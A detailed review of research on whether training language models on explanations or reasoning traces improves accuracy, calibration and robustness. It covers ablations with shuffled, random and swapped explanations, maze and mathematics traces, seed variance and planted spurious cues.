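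Much of this correlation follows from the definition of ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The reduction in ECE equals the rise in accuracy minus the rise in average confidence, so a gain in accuracy lowers ECE unless average confidence rises at least as much. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports this effect in a different setting, where reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that explanations make a model better at recognising its own mistakes.

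The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is a different property from ECE. Without written reasoning, the probability that a model gave to the words of its answer was a good indicator of whether the answer was right. With reasoning, it became a worse indicator, even where accuracy improved, because the reasoning text usually contains an answer before the model states it. In one example, a model concluded that a length was 3 inches when it was 2, and the probability of its wrong answer rose as it wrote. Agreement among ten sampled answers, the measure that Zhu and colleagues used, stayed reliable and often improved. Each sample contains new reasoning, so an uncertain model can reach different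 conclusions.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models without instruction tuning were underconfident on GSM8K when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most frequent answer was almost always right but led the others by only a small margin, so the level of agreement among a model's answers can be a misleading measure of its accuracy.

### The link with task difficulty

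Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to task difficulty. They tried three measures of difficulty: the length of GPT-3.5's explanations for the task, the length of LLaMA-2's explanations before any fine-tuning, and the accuracy of the label-only student, with lower accuracy indicating a harder task.

| Measure of difficulty | Correlation with gain in accuracy | Correlation with gain in calibration |
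|---|---|---|
| Length of GPT-3.5's explanations | 0.001 | 0.116 |
| Length of LLaMA-2's explanations | 0.706 | 0.780 |
| Low accuracy of the label-only student | 0.930 | 0.972 |

For the length of LLaMA-2's explanations, the fitted line is

ΔAcc = 0.0029 × length − 0.5567

Setting ΔAcc to zero gives a break-even length of 0.5567 / 0.0029, or about 192. The unit is probably characters, so this would be roughly two lines of text. The formula predicts a loss of 12 points at a length of 150 and a gain of 31 points at 300. These predictions are rough because length accounts for only about half of the variation between datasets. Zhu and colleagues report that two more datasets, one on whether film reviews are subjective and one on tracking coin flips, followed the trend.

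The formula for the label-only student's accuracy appears to contain a misprint. As published, it reads

ΔAcc = 0.8031 × Acc + 0.6730

If the coefficient of Acc were positive, explanations would add at least 67 percentage points on every task, and more on easier ones, which contradicts the 11 losses. If it is negative, ΔAcc = 0.6730 − 0.8031 × Acc, so explanations help when the label-only student scores below about 84 percent and hurt when it scores above that.

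Even the corrected formula is partly circular. ΔAcc is the accuracy with explanations minus Acc, so a low Acc automatically raises ΔAcc. Adding Acc to both sides gives a predicted accuracy with explanations of 0.67 + 0.20 × Acc, so students trained on explanations tended to score between 67 and 87 percent whatever the task, and the gain depended mostly on how badly the label-only student did.

The length of GPT-3.5's explanations had no relation to the gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's training data distorts the lengths. But they had validated this same measure against an established score of dataset difficulty, with a correlation of 0.895 on seven datasets. So their results are better evidence for a practical rule, that explanations help where a student trained only on labels does badly, than for a general law about difficulty.

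### Checks with other models and teachers

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with Qwen-7B, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and the larger LLaMA-2-13B as students. Explanations still lowered accuracy on some tasks for every student, and the correlation between the two effects was at least 0.988, though the slopes differed. The researchers reached the same conclusions with explanations from two stronger teachers, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini, with prompts written by other people, and with training on several tasks at once.

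A search over learning rates and numbers of training passes did not change the direction of the effect on three datasets, but it reduced the drop on QQP from 9.2 to 4.7 points. About half of the original drop on QQP therefore came from training settings that suited labels better than explanations.

Poor explanations seem an unlikely cause. GPT-4o judged 360 of them and called only one unhelpful, and a human reviewer overruled that judgment. However, this check was lenient because a filter had already removed explanations that ended with a wrong answer. The text itself mattered, since filler tokens of the same length caused no comparable loss.

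### Model-written and human explanations compared

Zhu and colleagues had no human explanations for comparison. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, compared human and model-written explanations on 840 e-SNLI pairs and on HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims with medical evidence. Four language models wrote a one-sentence explanation for each example. The researchers fine-tuned four BERT-type classifiers with either these or the human explanations as input, and gave the same kinds of input to three large language models that they prompted without any training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, compared with giving no explanation.

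| Classifiers | Dataset | Human explanations | Model-written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT type | e-SNLI | +29 | +8 to +19 |
| Fine-tuned BERT type | HealthFC | +3 | +4 to +7 |
| Prompted language models | e-SNLI | +15 | −16 to −7 |
| Prompted language models | HealthFC | −9 | −8 to +5 |

For the fine-tuned classifiers, model-written explanations were at least as useful as human ones on HealthFC but much less useful on e-SNLI. Label leakage, which is common in the human e-SNLI explanations, may explain the difference. Dhaini and colleagues told their models not to hint at the label, which probably made the explanations more genuine but less useful for predicting it. HealthFC's explanations summarise medical findings, which a classifier can use as extra evidence.

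The gains do not show how well the method would work in deployment, because the classifiers received an explanation for every test example, written by models that had seen the correct label. The experiment compares two sources of text as input, so it provides little evidence about whether training on either would help a model that must answer without being given an explanation. The results also varied by several points between classifiers, which makes the small differences on HealthFC uncertain.

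### Replications on newer models

The dementia experiment by Su and colleagues is the closest replication with newer students. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B in 504 configurations, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the form of the explanation and the method of sampling answers. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who develops dementia than to a random person who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Label-only students averaged 0.734, while those that explained before answering averaged 0.604 with free prose and 0.592 with numbered steps. The gap between label-only and free-prose students widened as the training set grew from 1,500 to 15,300 people, with the label-only average rising by 0.065 and the free-prose average by 0.030.

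The measure may account for part of the gap. After writing that a patient's history makes dementia likely, a model may give nearly the same high score to every such patient, which leaves little basis for ranking them. But the best free-prose model also made more outright errors on the 853 test patients, with 86 false alarms and 112 missed cases, compared with 26 and 98 for the best label-only model.

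A clinical expert judged a sample of the explanations medically accurate and faithful to the records. Five worked examples with explanations, placed in the prompt of an untrained model, also raised its average ROC-AUC from 0.563 to 0.648. The explanations thus contained useful information. The order of the training text made the difference, as a separate experiment with one configuration per model shows:

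| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B (ROC-AUC) | Qwen3-8B (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then the same explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

With 853 patients, each value has a standard error of about 0.02, so the small advantage of answering first over label-only training could be chance. The loss from explaining first on Qwen3-8B is too large to be chance. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Wadhwa and colleagues in which explanations also worked better after the label than before it on every model and dataset tested.

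Explanations did better in judging how persuasive an image is. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports results over five seeds for four models that read images and text. Training with written reasoning gave the highest accuracy on three of them and was competitive with label-only training on the fourth. Using five seeds makes this stronger evidence than a single run, and the results show that explanations do not always hurt performance on classification tasks.

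Label-only training also has a drawback if users need explanations. Prompting the label-only persuasion models to explain before answering lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 9.4 points. *TLRD* (2026), which studied predictions from tabular data, found that label-only models often ignored a request to explain or produced malformed text. One model classified a person as a student because the record listed a master's degree.

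### Tasks judged at a glance

People can often tell whether a review is positive without working through any steps, and a language model can likewise combine many weak signals from the text in one pass. A written explanation usually names only a few of these signals. If the model writes the explanation before answering, its answer depends heavily on whichever signals the explanation mentions.

Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the label-only student answered correctly and the explaining student got wrong. The explanation was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and restated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the explanation in only 2. One news item reported that Sun Microsystems, a computer company, had postponed a user conference. The explaining student discussed the company's decision and chose the label "business", but the correct label was "science and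 technology". Su and colleagues found a similar shift towards plausible but weak evidence. Their model that explained before answering gave weight to corneal disorders and duodenal ulcers, which indicate poor general health more than approaching dementia.

Since answers rarely contradict the explanation, the accuracy of a student that explains first is roughly the share of questions on which its explanation points to the right answer. Suppose this share is 88 percent for a sentiment task and 65 percent for arithmetic. If a label-only student scores 92 percent on sentiment and 15 percent on arithmetic, explaining first lowers accuracy by 4 points on sentiment but raises it by 50 points on arithmetic, even though the arithmetic explanations are worse.

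When Su and colleagues kept the same explanation in the training text but put the label first, performance recovered. This counts against the idea that performance fell mainly because the long explanation dominated the training loss and left too little weight on the label.

If faulty explanations cause the harm, the harm should shrink as students get better at writing explanations. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained students of five sizes on the outputs of one teacher, with its reasoning mode either on or off. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense, training on reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for a student with 0.5 billion parameters, made almost no difference at 1.5 billion, and raised accuracy by 8.1 points at 14 billion. The baseline students learned from the teacher's ordinary answers rather than bare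 labels, and the reasoning traces were much longer than GPT-3.5's explanations. Still, the results suggest that some of the losses Zhu and colleagues found reflect the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

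## Tests with shuffled, random and wrong explanations

Training on explanations could raise accuracy because of what they mean, but also because they add training text, vocabulary from the topic, and phrases that tend to occur with one answer or another. To separate these effects, researchers replace the explanations with text that lacks some property, train the model again, and measure how much of the gain remains. If the gain remains when the explanations are meaningless, understanding them cannot be its whole cause. Researchers can test the causes of losses in the same way. Zhu and colleagues used filler tokens to check that the length of their explanations did not cause the drop in accuracy.

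### What each corruption isolates

The table shows six ways to corrupt an explanation. Most of the examples use the copper question, but the third uses a conversation with a low rating because that type of corruption needs a label that many cases share.

| Replacement text | Example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | "Violin seventeen marsh orbit" | Length |
| Random words from all the explanations | "Oxygen metal absorbs cancer" | Length, vocabulary |
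| Random words from explanations with the same label | "Scripted robotic repetitive tone" | Length, vocabulary, link to the label |
| The explanation of another question | "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere" | Length, vocabulary, word order, truth |
| The explanation's own words, shuffled | "Conductor good copper a thermal is" | Length, vocabulary, link to the question |
| A false statement | "Copper is a poor thermal conductor" | Everything except truth |

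If two replacements differ in one property, the difference between their results estimates how much that property contributes. With E for the error on test questions, the share of the gain that survives a corruption is

S = (E_label-only − E_corrupted) / (E_label-only − E_real)

An S of 1 means that the corrupted text works as well as the real explanations, and 0 means that it works no better than labels alone. If real explanations barely help, the denominator is close to zero and S is not meaningful. A low S is also ambiguous, because corrupted text can itself lower accuracy. For example, a model that learns to write "copper is a poor thermal conductor" may answer worse as a result. A high S does not prove that the explanations' content is useless, since random words might reach the same accuracy through a different mechanism.

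These tests concern training. When explanations appear only in the prompt and the weights stay fixed, it seems to matter whether the explanations match the examples. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that swapping the explanations lowered average accuracy by 4 to 10 points compared with a selection of matched ones.

### Random words in conversation ratings

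In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, an open language model from 2023, to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They used six datasets, which gave 18 pairs of dataset and task, each with 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. For each pair, they trained one copy of the model to write only the rating and another to write the rating and an explanation. An explanation for a low naturalness rating might mention repetitive phrasing and a tone that does not suit the user's request.

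The test loss, computed on the ratings alone, was lower with explanations in all 18 pairs. The squared error of the ratings after one pass over the data was lower in 17 pairs and equal in the other.

Three language models rated each conversation and explained their ratings under four different prompts. The label was the average of the 12 ratings, and one of the three models merged the 12 explanations into one. Mistral-7B therefore learned to reproduce other models' judgments from text that explained them, which might not make its ratings better by human standards. However, Shah and colleagues also tested on 500 conversations that experts had rated, where the squared error was lower with explanations in all 18 comparisons. These conversations were probably easy to rate, because the set includes only those on which two experts agreed about all three qualities.

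The researchers used naturalness ratings and a mixture of the six datasets for the test with random words. The table shows squared errors averaged over seven test sets, one from each dataset plus the expert-rated set.

| Text that accompanies the rating in training | Average squared error | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
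| Words from all explanations, common ones more often | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Words from explanations with the same rating, common ones more often | 0.0159 | 37% |
| Words from all explanations, equally often | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Words from explanations with the same rating, equally often | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Original explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

The errors are presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the typical error fell from about 0.54 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the model trained on real explanations.

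Random dictionary words helped little, and on three of the seven test sets they were no better than labels alone. Random words from the explanations helped on all seven. Choosing those words from explanations with the same rating added at most 8 percent of the gain, which could easily be chance because each condition has only one reported run. Nearly half of the gain appeared only with the original explanations.

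That remainder combines the effects of word order, truth and fit to the particular conversation. The experiment cannot separate the three because Shah and colleagues' "shuffled" condition draws words from the whole dataset instead of reordering each explanation's own words. Part of the remainder may also come from explanations repeating the label. The original explanations tend to open with a verdict on how natural the response is, and cutting them to 25 to 50 words kept most of their benefit. A different type of explanation, which described confidence in the rating, worked about as well. Shah and colleagues' example of this type also contains the verdict: "I am highly confident this response is unnatural."

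### Corrupted explanations as inputs

In *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, Cui and Chen (2023) studied explanations that a classifier reads, using TACRED and two similar relation datasets, Spouse and Disease. In an earlier method, ExpBERT, people write a few dozen hints for the whole task, for example that two people went on a honeymoon, which suggests that they are married. BERT reads each sentence once with each hint, and a small classifier combines the results.

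The researchers compared fine-tuning all of BERT's weights with training only the classifier on top of a frozen BERT. In another test, they replaced the hints with a placeholder made of the two names from the sentence with four invented tokens between them. The table shows F1 scores for BERT.

| Text added to the sentence | Spouse, fine-tuned | Disease, fine-tuned | TACRED, fine-tuned | Spouse, frozen | Disease, frozen |
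|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 57.8 | 66.8 | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| Human explanations | 76.0 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 63.5 | 52.4 |
| Placeholder that training adjusts | 76.7 | 57.3 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 53.5 |
| Fixed random placeholder | 74.9 | 56.2 | 66.9 | Failed to train | 45.4 |

Human explanations added 10.6 points on Spouse when BERT was frozen, but only 0.5 when it was fine-tuned. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the same three datasets, the explanations lowered its score on each by 0.6 to 1.8 points. This agrees with Hase and Bansal's null result on TACRED. Explanations apparently help a frozen model by supplying information that a fine-tuned model can learn from the labels.

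Cui and Chen then replaced a growing share of the words in the human explanations with random ones, so that "honeymoon" might become "frog". In the fine-tuned models, even replacing every word made no significant difference, but the explanations had given those models almost no gain to begin with, so this result is weak evidence about what makes explanations work. In the frozen models, the gain on Disease did not shrink at all. The gain on Spouse shrank as more words were replaced, though fully random text still did better than no explanations. The words' meaning therefore accounts for part of the gain on Spouse and apparently none of the smaller gain on Disease.

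Cui and Chen conclude that explanations help mainly by providing extra context space, meaning text that the model can use to enrich its representation of the sentence. Their best evidence is that the adjustable placeholder scored at least as well as the human explanations in every column. However, the placeholder also learns from the labels, and in a frozen model it adds about 3,000 adjustable numbers that can store information about the task. When its values were random and fixed, frozen BERT did worse on Disease than with no added text and failed to train on Spouse, so space alone was not enough. Random words may have succeeded because the classifier receives more representations of each sentence (41 instead of one for Spouse, which has 41 hints), whether or not the hints make sense.

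### Traces from the wrong maze

A reasoning trace comes before the answer both in training and in use, so one might expect a corrupted trace to do more damage than a corrupted explanation. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the task of finding a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always expands the one with the lowest estimated total path length. Each step in the trace gives a cell's coordinates, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. A program can check every step, which is rarely possible with prose.

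The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned only the solutions, another learned a correct trace and then the solution, and a third learned a trace from a different maze and then the correct solution. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the steps written as English sentences. All the models in the table trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. Wilson and depth-first mazes both have no loops, but depth-first mazes have longer corridors. Cave mazes have open chambers. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes solved.

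| Model | Training text | Wilson mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Solution only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch | Correct trace | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Solution only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct trace | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped trace | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

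The models trained from scratch kept the whole gain with swapped traces. Other models, trained on mazes with loops, solved 89.1 percent of new mazes of the same type with swapped traces and 56.2 percent with correct ones. With a second seed, the scores were 86.8 and 64.9 percent.

A swapped trace doesn't match the maze it is paired with, but it still shows which cells are neighbours and how distances add up. The models may learn general facts about grids from it.

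A model that learns from swapped traces must also solve the maze without relying on the trace, whereas a model that learns from correct traces can come to depend on what it writes. Among models trained on Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model wrote malformed steps in 36 percent of its traces across all five types of test maze, compared with 10 percent for the swapped-trace model. Models also often wrote until they reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid solution. Swapped traces may therefore have an advantage because models trained on correct traces depend on long traces that they write badly, especially on unfamiliar mazes.

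Valmeekam and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than correctness. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, they varied the share of traces they swapped. Accuracy was 64.7 percent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 percent with half and 60.0 percent with three quarters. With all of them swapped, it recovered to at least the level of the correct-trace model. *Position* (2025), an essay against treating traces as thoughts, also suggests that models benefit from a consistent pattern to fit. This resembles the theoretical result of Joshi, Magen and colleagues on mixed sources.

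Further training with RLVR did not make the traces more accurate. In the model trained on correct traces for mazes with loops, RLVR raised accuracy on those mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

In the pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, however, the connection between trace and problem was essential to the benefit. Training on solutions alone did better than training on swapped traces on four of the five maze types, and on the fifth both methods solved under 1 percent. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, and swapping them removed the entire gain. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the rest because swapped traces did far better than no fine-tuning.

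### Broken reasoning in mathematics

The most detailed experiments with natural-language traces use competition mathematics. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from a reasoning model. They corrupted the traces in different ways and averaged accuracy over four tests. When they changed the steps, they left the final worked solution after the trace intact.

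| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the worked solution | 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Shuffling the steps gives the clearest evidence, because it keeps every word and number within them but removes the whole gain. Removing all phrases such as "wait" and "but" lowered the score by only 3.3 points.

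Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so each average has a standard error of about 3 points. The accuracy lost by training on wrong answers or partly random digits could be due to chance, but the true losses could also be twice as large as those measured. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may be sound up to a single mistake, so using such traces for training leaves some correct reasoning in place. The content of the traces clearly matters at the extreme, since the model trained on entirely random digits could no longer do mathematics.

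Inserting steps from other problems is the closest equivalent to swapping maze traces, and it left the model 12 points worse than before fine-tuning. Like Qwen3-8B, this model was already pretrained. A pretrained model probably uses what it writes when it solves a problem, and training on unrelated steps may make it do so less. A model trained from scratch hasn't yet learned to do this. The results for pretrained models are therefore the better guide to the effects of fine-tuning as developers do it today.

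### Weighing the rival accounts

Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as regularization, meaning that they keep a model from fitting accidents in its training data, much as noise added to images can improve a vision model. Their training curves are consistent with this, since the test loss of label-only models often rose after the first pass over the data, while the loss of models with explanations stayed stable. But they measured the errors of the random-word models after one pass, when overfitting had barely begun, so the share of the gain that dictionary words preserved, 21 percent, might be larger after longer training.

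Writing any text before an answer could help a model, because each additional token gives it another step of processing. This may explain part of the gain from swapped maze traces, though Valmeekam and colleagues did not test meaningless filler of the same length. In mathematics, longer output alone did not raise accuracy. After training on traces with 67 percent of the steps deleted, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote nine times as much text as before, but its accuracy fell from 56.7 to 53.5 percent. Model size may also affect how much the form of an explanation matters. *Show Me How It's Done* reports that larger models gained almost equally from explanations of any form or length, while smaller models gained more from detailed ones.

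The clearest evidence that topical vocabulary helps comes from the conversation ratings, where using words from the explanations instead of dictionary words preserved another 24 percent of the gain. Words such as "robotic" and "repetitive" name the criteria for a low rating, so a list of them conveys much of what a rater looks for. Vocabulary should help less when the question already contains the important words, as the copper question does.

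The content of the explanations best explains the effect that remains in the ratings, the effect of step order in mathematics and Qwen3-8B's gain on depth-first mazes. But correct content helps only if the model uses it. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that, in natural-language question answering, models trained on traces verified by a program had the lowest final accuracy. On one dataset, a small Llama model wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer in up to 95 percent of cases. Training on traces from DeepSeek's R1 gave the highest accuracy for all but one model. However, the two sets of traces also differed in style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness.

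The most direct test of conceptual explanations would be to train one model to write "copper is a good thermal conductor" and another to write "copper is a poor thermal conductor", using the same labels, and compare both with a model trained only on the labels. None of these experiments does this. The closest ones use wrong answers and random digits in mathematics, which involve calculation steps rather than general statements about the world.

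## Measurements of stability

Most of the experiments so far measured accuracy. A few measured calibration, which Zhu and colleagues found to rise and fall with accuracy. The evidence on stability is much more uneven, with detailed experiments on misleading cues and later training but very few on variation across random seeds or on attacks.

### Spread across seeds

To test whether explanations make training more repeatable, researchers must train several models with them and several without, then compare the standard deviations of the two groups. Few have published both figures. Camburu and colleagues published them for InferSent on e-SNLI. *NILE* (2020) gives figures for a later system on the same task. The system writes a candidate explanation for each possible label and uses these explanations to choose a label. One version chooses the label first and adds the explanation afterwards,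 so it can serve as the label-only comparison.

| Source | Arrangement | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | Label-only | 84.01 | 0.25 |
| Camburu and colleagues | Explanation as auxiliary target | 83.96 | 0.26 |
| Camburu and colleagues | Label predicted from the written explanation alone | 81.59 | 0.45 |
| *NILE* | Label first, explanation attached afterwards | 91.77 | 0.06 |
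| *NILE* | Label chosen with the help of explanations, three versions | 84.53 to 88.30 | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| *NILE* | Label chosen with the help of explanations, a fourth version | 90.17 | 2.76 |

None of these arrangements has a smaller standard deviation than its label-only comparison. The 2.76 comes almost entirely from one bad seed and falls to 0.20 without that run. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and with five in each group, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. Detecting a halving of the standard deviation would take roughly 18 runs in each group.

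Among newer work, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* reports standard deviations over five seeds for both kinds of training, and uses the seeds to check that its accuracy gains are reliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained on reasoning in all three of their runs, so they have no label-only group. From three runs, they could say only that the true standard deviation of accuracy probably lies between 2.3 and 27.7 points, and the spread led them to withdraw five conclusions they had already written. The model's traces varied much less than its accuracy. They were entirely in Greek in all three runs, and their average length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

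The effect of the random seed also depends on the task. In ordinary fine-tuning without explanations, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 4.3 points on RTE, a small textual inference test. Individual answers can change even when the score is stable. On BoolQ, two runs gave the same answer to only 94.8 percent of the questions on average.

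Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured this kind of agreement for explanations that highlight words. They added a second term to the training loss, which pushes the model's attention towards the words that people highlighted, and trained each model with three seeds. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of runs that agree on an example, averaged over the examples, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kamp and colleagues expected highlights to increase agreement between runs. With highlights, agreement rose on 10 of 14 task versions for BERT and on 8 of 14 for Pythia, a small open language model. The changes ranged from a drop of 0.06 to a rise of 0.09. If highlights made no difference, 18 or more rises out of 28 would occur about 9 percent of the time. Kamp and colleagues conclude that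 highlights do not guarantee more stable predictions. The work above includes no comparable measurement for free-text explanations.

### Cues that datasets contain by accident

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained over 700 models to find out whether explanations reduce reliance on misleading cues. They used the base and large versions of T5 and BART and the medium and large versions of GPT-2, all with between 140 and 774 million parameters. They trained each model on either 1,000 to 100,000 textual inference examples with e-SNLI explanations or 1,000 to 7,598 CommonsenseQA examples with ECQA explanations. They ran each setup with five seeds for textual inference and ten for CommonsenseQA.

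The models wrote the answer before the explanation. The training data also included a second copy of every question with only the answer, because leaving these copies out had given worse results. Training continued until accuracy on separate validation data stopped improving, so it did not end early for the label-only models, as it may have for GPT-2 in the e-CARE experiment.

Ross and colleagues identified cues by looking for words that accompany one label more often than chance would explain. In the textual inference data, for example, a pair of sentences containing "sleeping" is unusually likely to be a contradiction. They found 3,496 such cues in that data and only 43 in CommonsenseQA. They also collected a "hard" set of test questions on which the cues point to a wrong answer, such as a pair with "sleeping" that is not a contradiction. Experts created two further tests of textual inference.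 CAD contains sentences that people edited to change the label, and HANS contains pairs in which similar wording misleads a model that relies on it.

On textual inference, explanations made BART and GPT-2 less reliant on cues when training data were scarce. With more data, explanations made every model except BART-large worse on some measures. T5 did worse on HANS with explanations at every amount of data, although T5-large improved on another measure, the gap between easy and hard questions. On CommonsenseQA, the large BART and GPT-2 models generally improved, while the smaller models and both T5 models tended to get worse with the full training set. But most improvements on the hard questions were no larger than their standard errors. Within each family, explanations usually helped larger models more or hurt them less.

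Ross and colleagues also shuffled the explanations between examples to test whether any extra text would have the same effect. The table shows accuracy on textual inference after training on 1,000 examples, with standard errors over five seeds in brackets.

| Model | Test | Label-only (%) | Change with real explanations (points) | Change with shuffled explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
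| BART-base | Hard questions | 56.9 | +1.4 (0.5) | −4.4 (1.5) |
| BART-base | CAD | 57.9 | +1.0 (0.6) | −5.6 (1.1) |
| BART-large | Hard questions | 73.8 | +2.0 (0.9) | −2.5 (1.6) |
| BART-large | CAD | 71.2 | +1.8 (0.3) | −2.1 (0.5) |
| GPT-2 medium | Hard questions | 47.6 | +3.6 (2.2) | 0.0 (3.1) |
| GPT-2 medium | CAD | 48.8 | +0.8 (0.7) | −2.5 (1.0) |
| T5-large | Hard questions | 75.5 | −0.4 (1.1) | −2.6 (1.3) |
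| T5-large | CAD | 71.1 | +0.6 (0.5) | −0.2 (0.2) |

Shuffled explanations never helped on these two tests and usually made results worse, so the small gains depended on the content of the explanations. This counts against the idea that explanations work mainly as regularization. Shuffled text did better than real explanations on HANS for two of the models, but with so few training examples, the label-only models scored only 50 to 53 percent there, hardly better than guessing.

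The gains are uncertain even where they exceed the standard errors in brackets, because those leave out the error from the choice of questions. The hard set has only 333 questions, so a score of 74 percent has a standard error of 2.4 points from this source alone. Across all the setups, the effects of explanations on CAD and on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27, so a model that improves on one test may not improve on the other.

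The type of explanation mattered too. ECQA has texts on why the right option is right ("positive"), texts on why the others are wrong ("negative"), and texts that combine both. With 1,000 examples, positive explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.2 points, from 48.3 percent, while negative ones lowered it by 4.1 and combined ones by 2.3. Performance on the hard questions changed in the same directions. But for GPT-2 medium, all three types helped, and the combined texts helped slightly more than the positive ones.

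Ross and colleagues tried to rule out length as the cause by cutting the longer texts to 96 tokens, and the harm remained. But the negative and combined explanations average about 60 tokens, compared with 29 for the positive ones, so the limit leaves most of them intact. Length could still account for part of the difference.

### Planted cues

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted the cues themselves so they could control each cue's strength. In one task, a model decides whether a social media post is offensive. For training, they chose 500 offensive posts that mention a username with an @ sign and 500 inoffensive posts that don't. A model that checks only for the @ sign would label every training post correctly, but it would be right only about half the time on the test set, where the sign has almost no connection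 with the label.

One test post reads "@AnonymousCookie I can't wait to see the new planet of the apes." GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, classified it as offensive after training on labels alone. After training to write an explanation before the label, it wrote that the post does not imply anything offensive and then classified it correctly.

Ludan and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses because of the cue and how closely its answers correlate with the cue's presence in the test. A model that follows the @ sign on half of the test posts would get 50 percent of those posts right. If it ignored the sign on the other half and matched the 79 percent accuracy that label-only GPT-3 reached without a planted cue, its overall accuracy would be 64.5 percent, and the correlation between its answers and the sign would be about 0.5.

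Their main experiment used four cues: the length of the text, whether its first verb is in the present tense, whether its first noun is plural, and which of two groups a program assigned the text to. In each training set of 1,000 examples, the cue matched the label perfectly. The table shows averages over the four cues for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). CREAK asks whether a factual claim is true, and SBIC is the collection of social media posts.

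| Task | Training | Accuracy without a cue (%) | Accuracy with a cue (%) | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | Label-only | 84.2 | 69.1 | 0.540 |
| CREAK | Explain-then-answer | 85.0 | 79.1 | 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | Label-only | 91.6 | 71.4 | 0.494 |
| e-SNLI | Explain-then-answer | 89.2 | 84.4 | 0.179 |
| SBIC | Label-only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 0.363 |
| SBIC | Explain-then-answer | 75.0 | 70.4 | 0.161 |
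| ComVE | Label-only | 97.0 | 91.9 | 0.140 |
| ComVE | Explain-then-answer | 95.6 | 91.7 | 0.095 |

Explanations helped most on tasks where the label-only model relied most on the cue. On ComVE, that model hardly used the cues, and explanations barely changed accuracy. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks.

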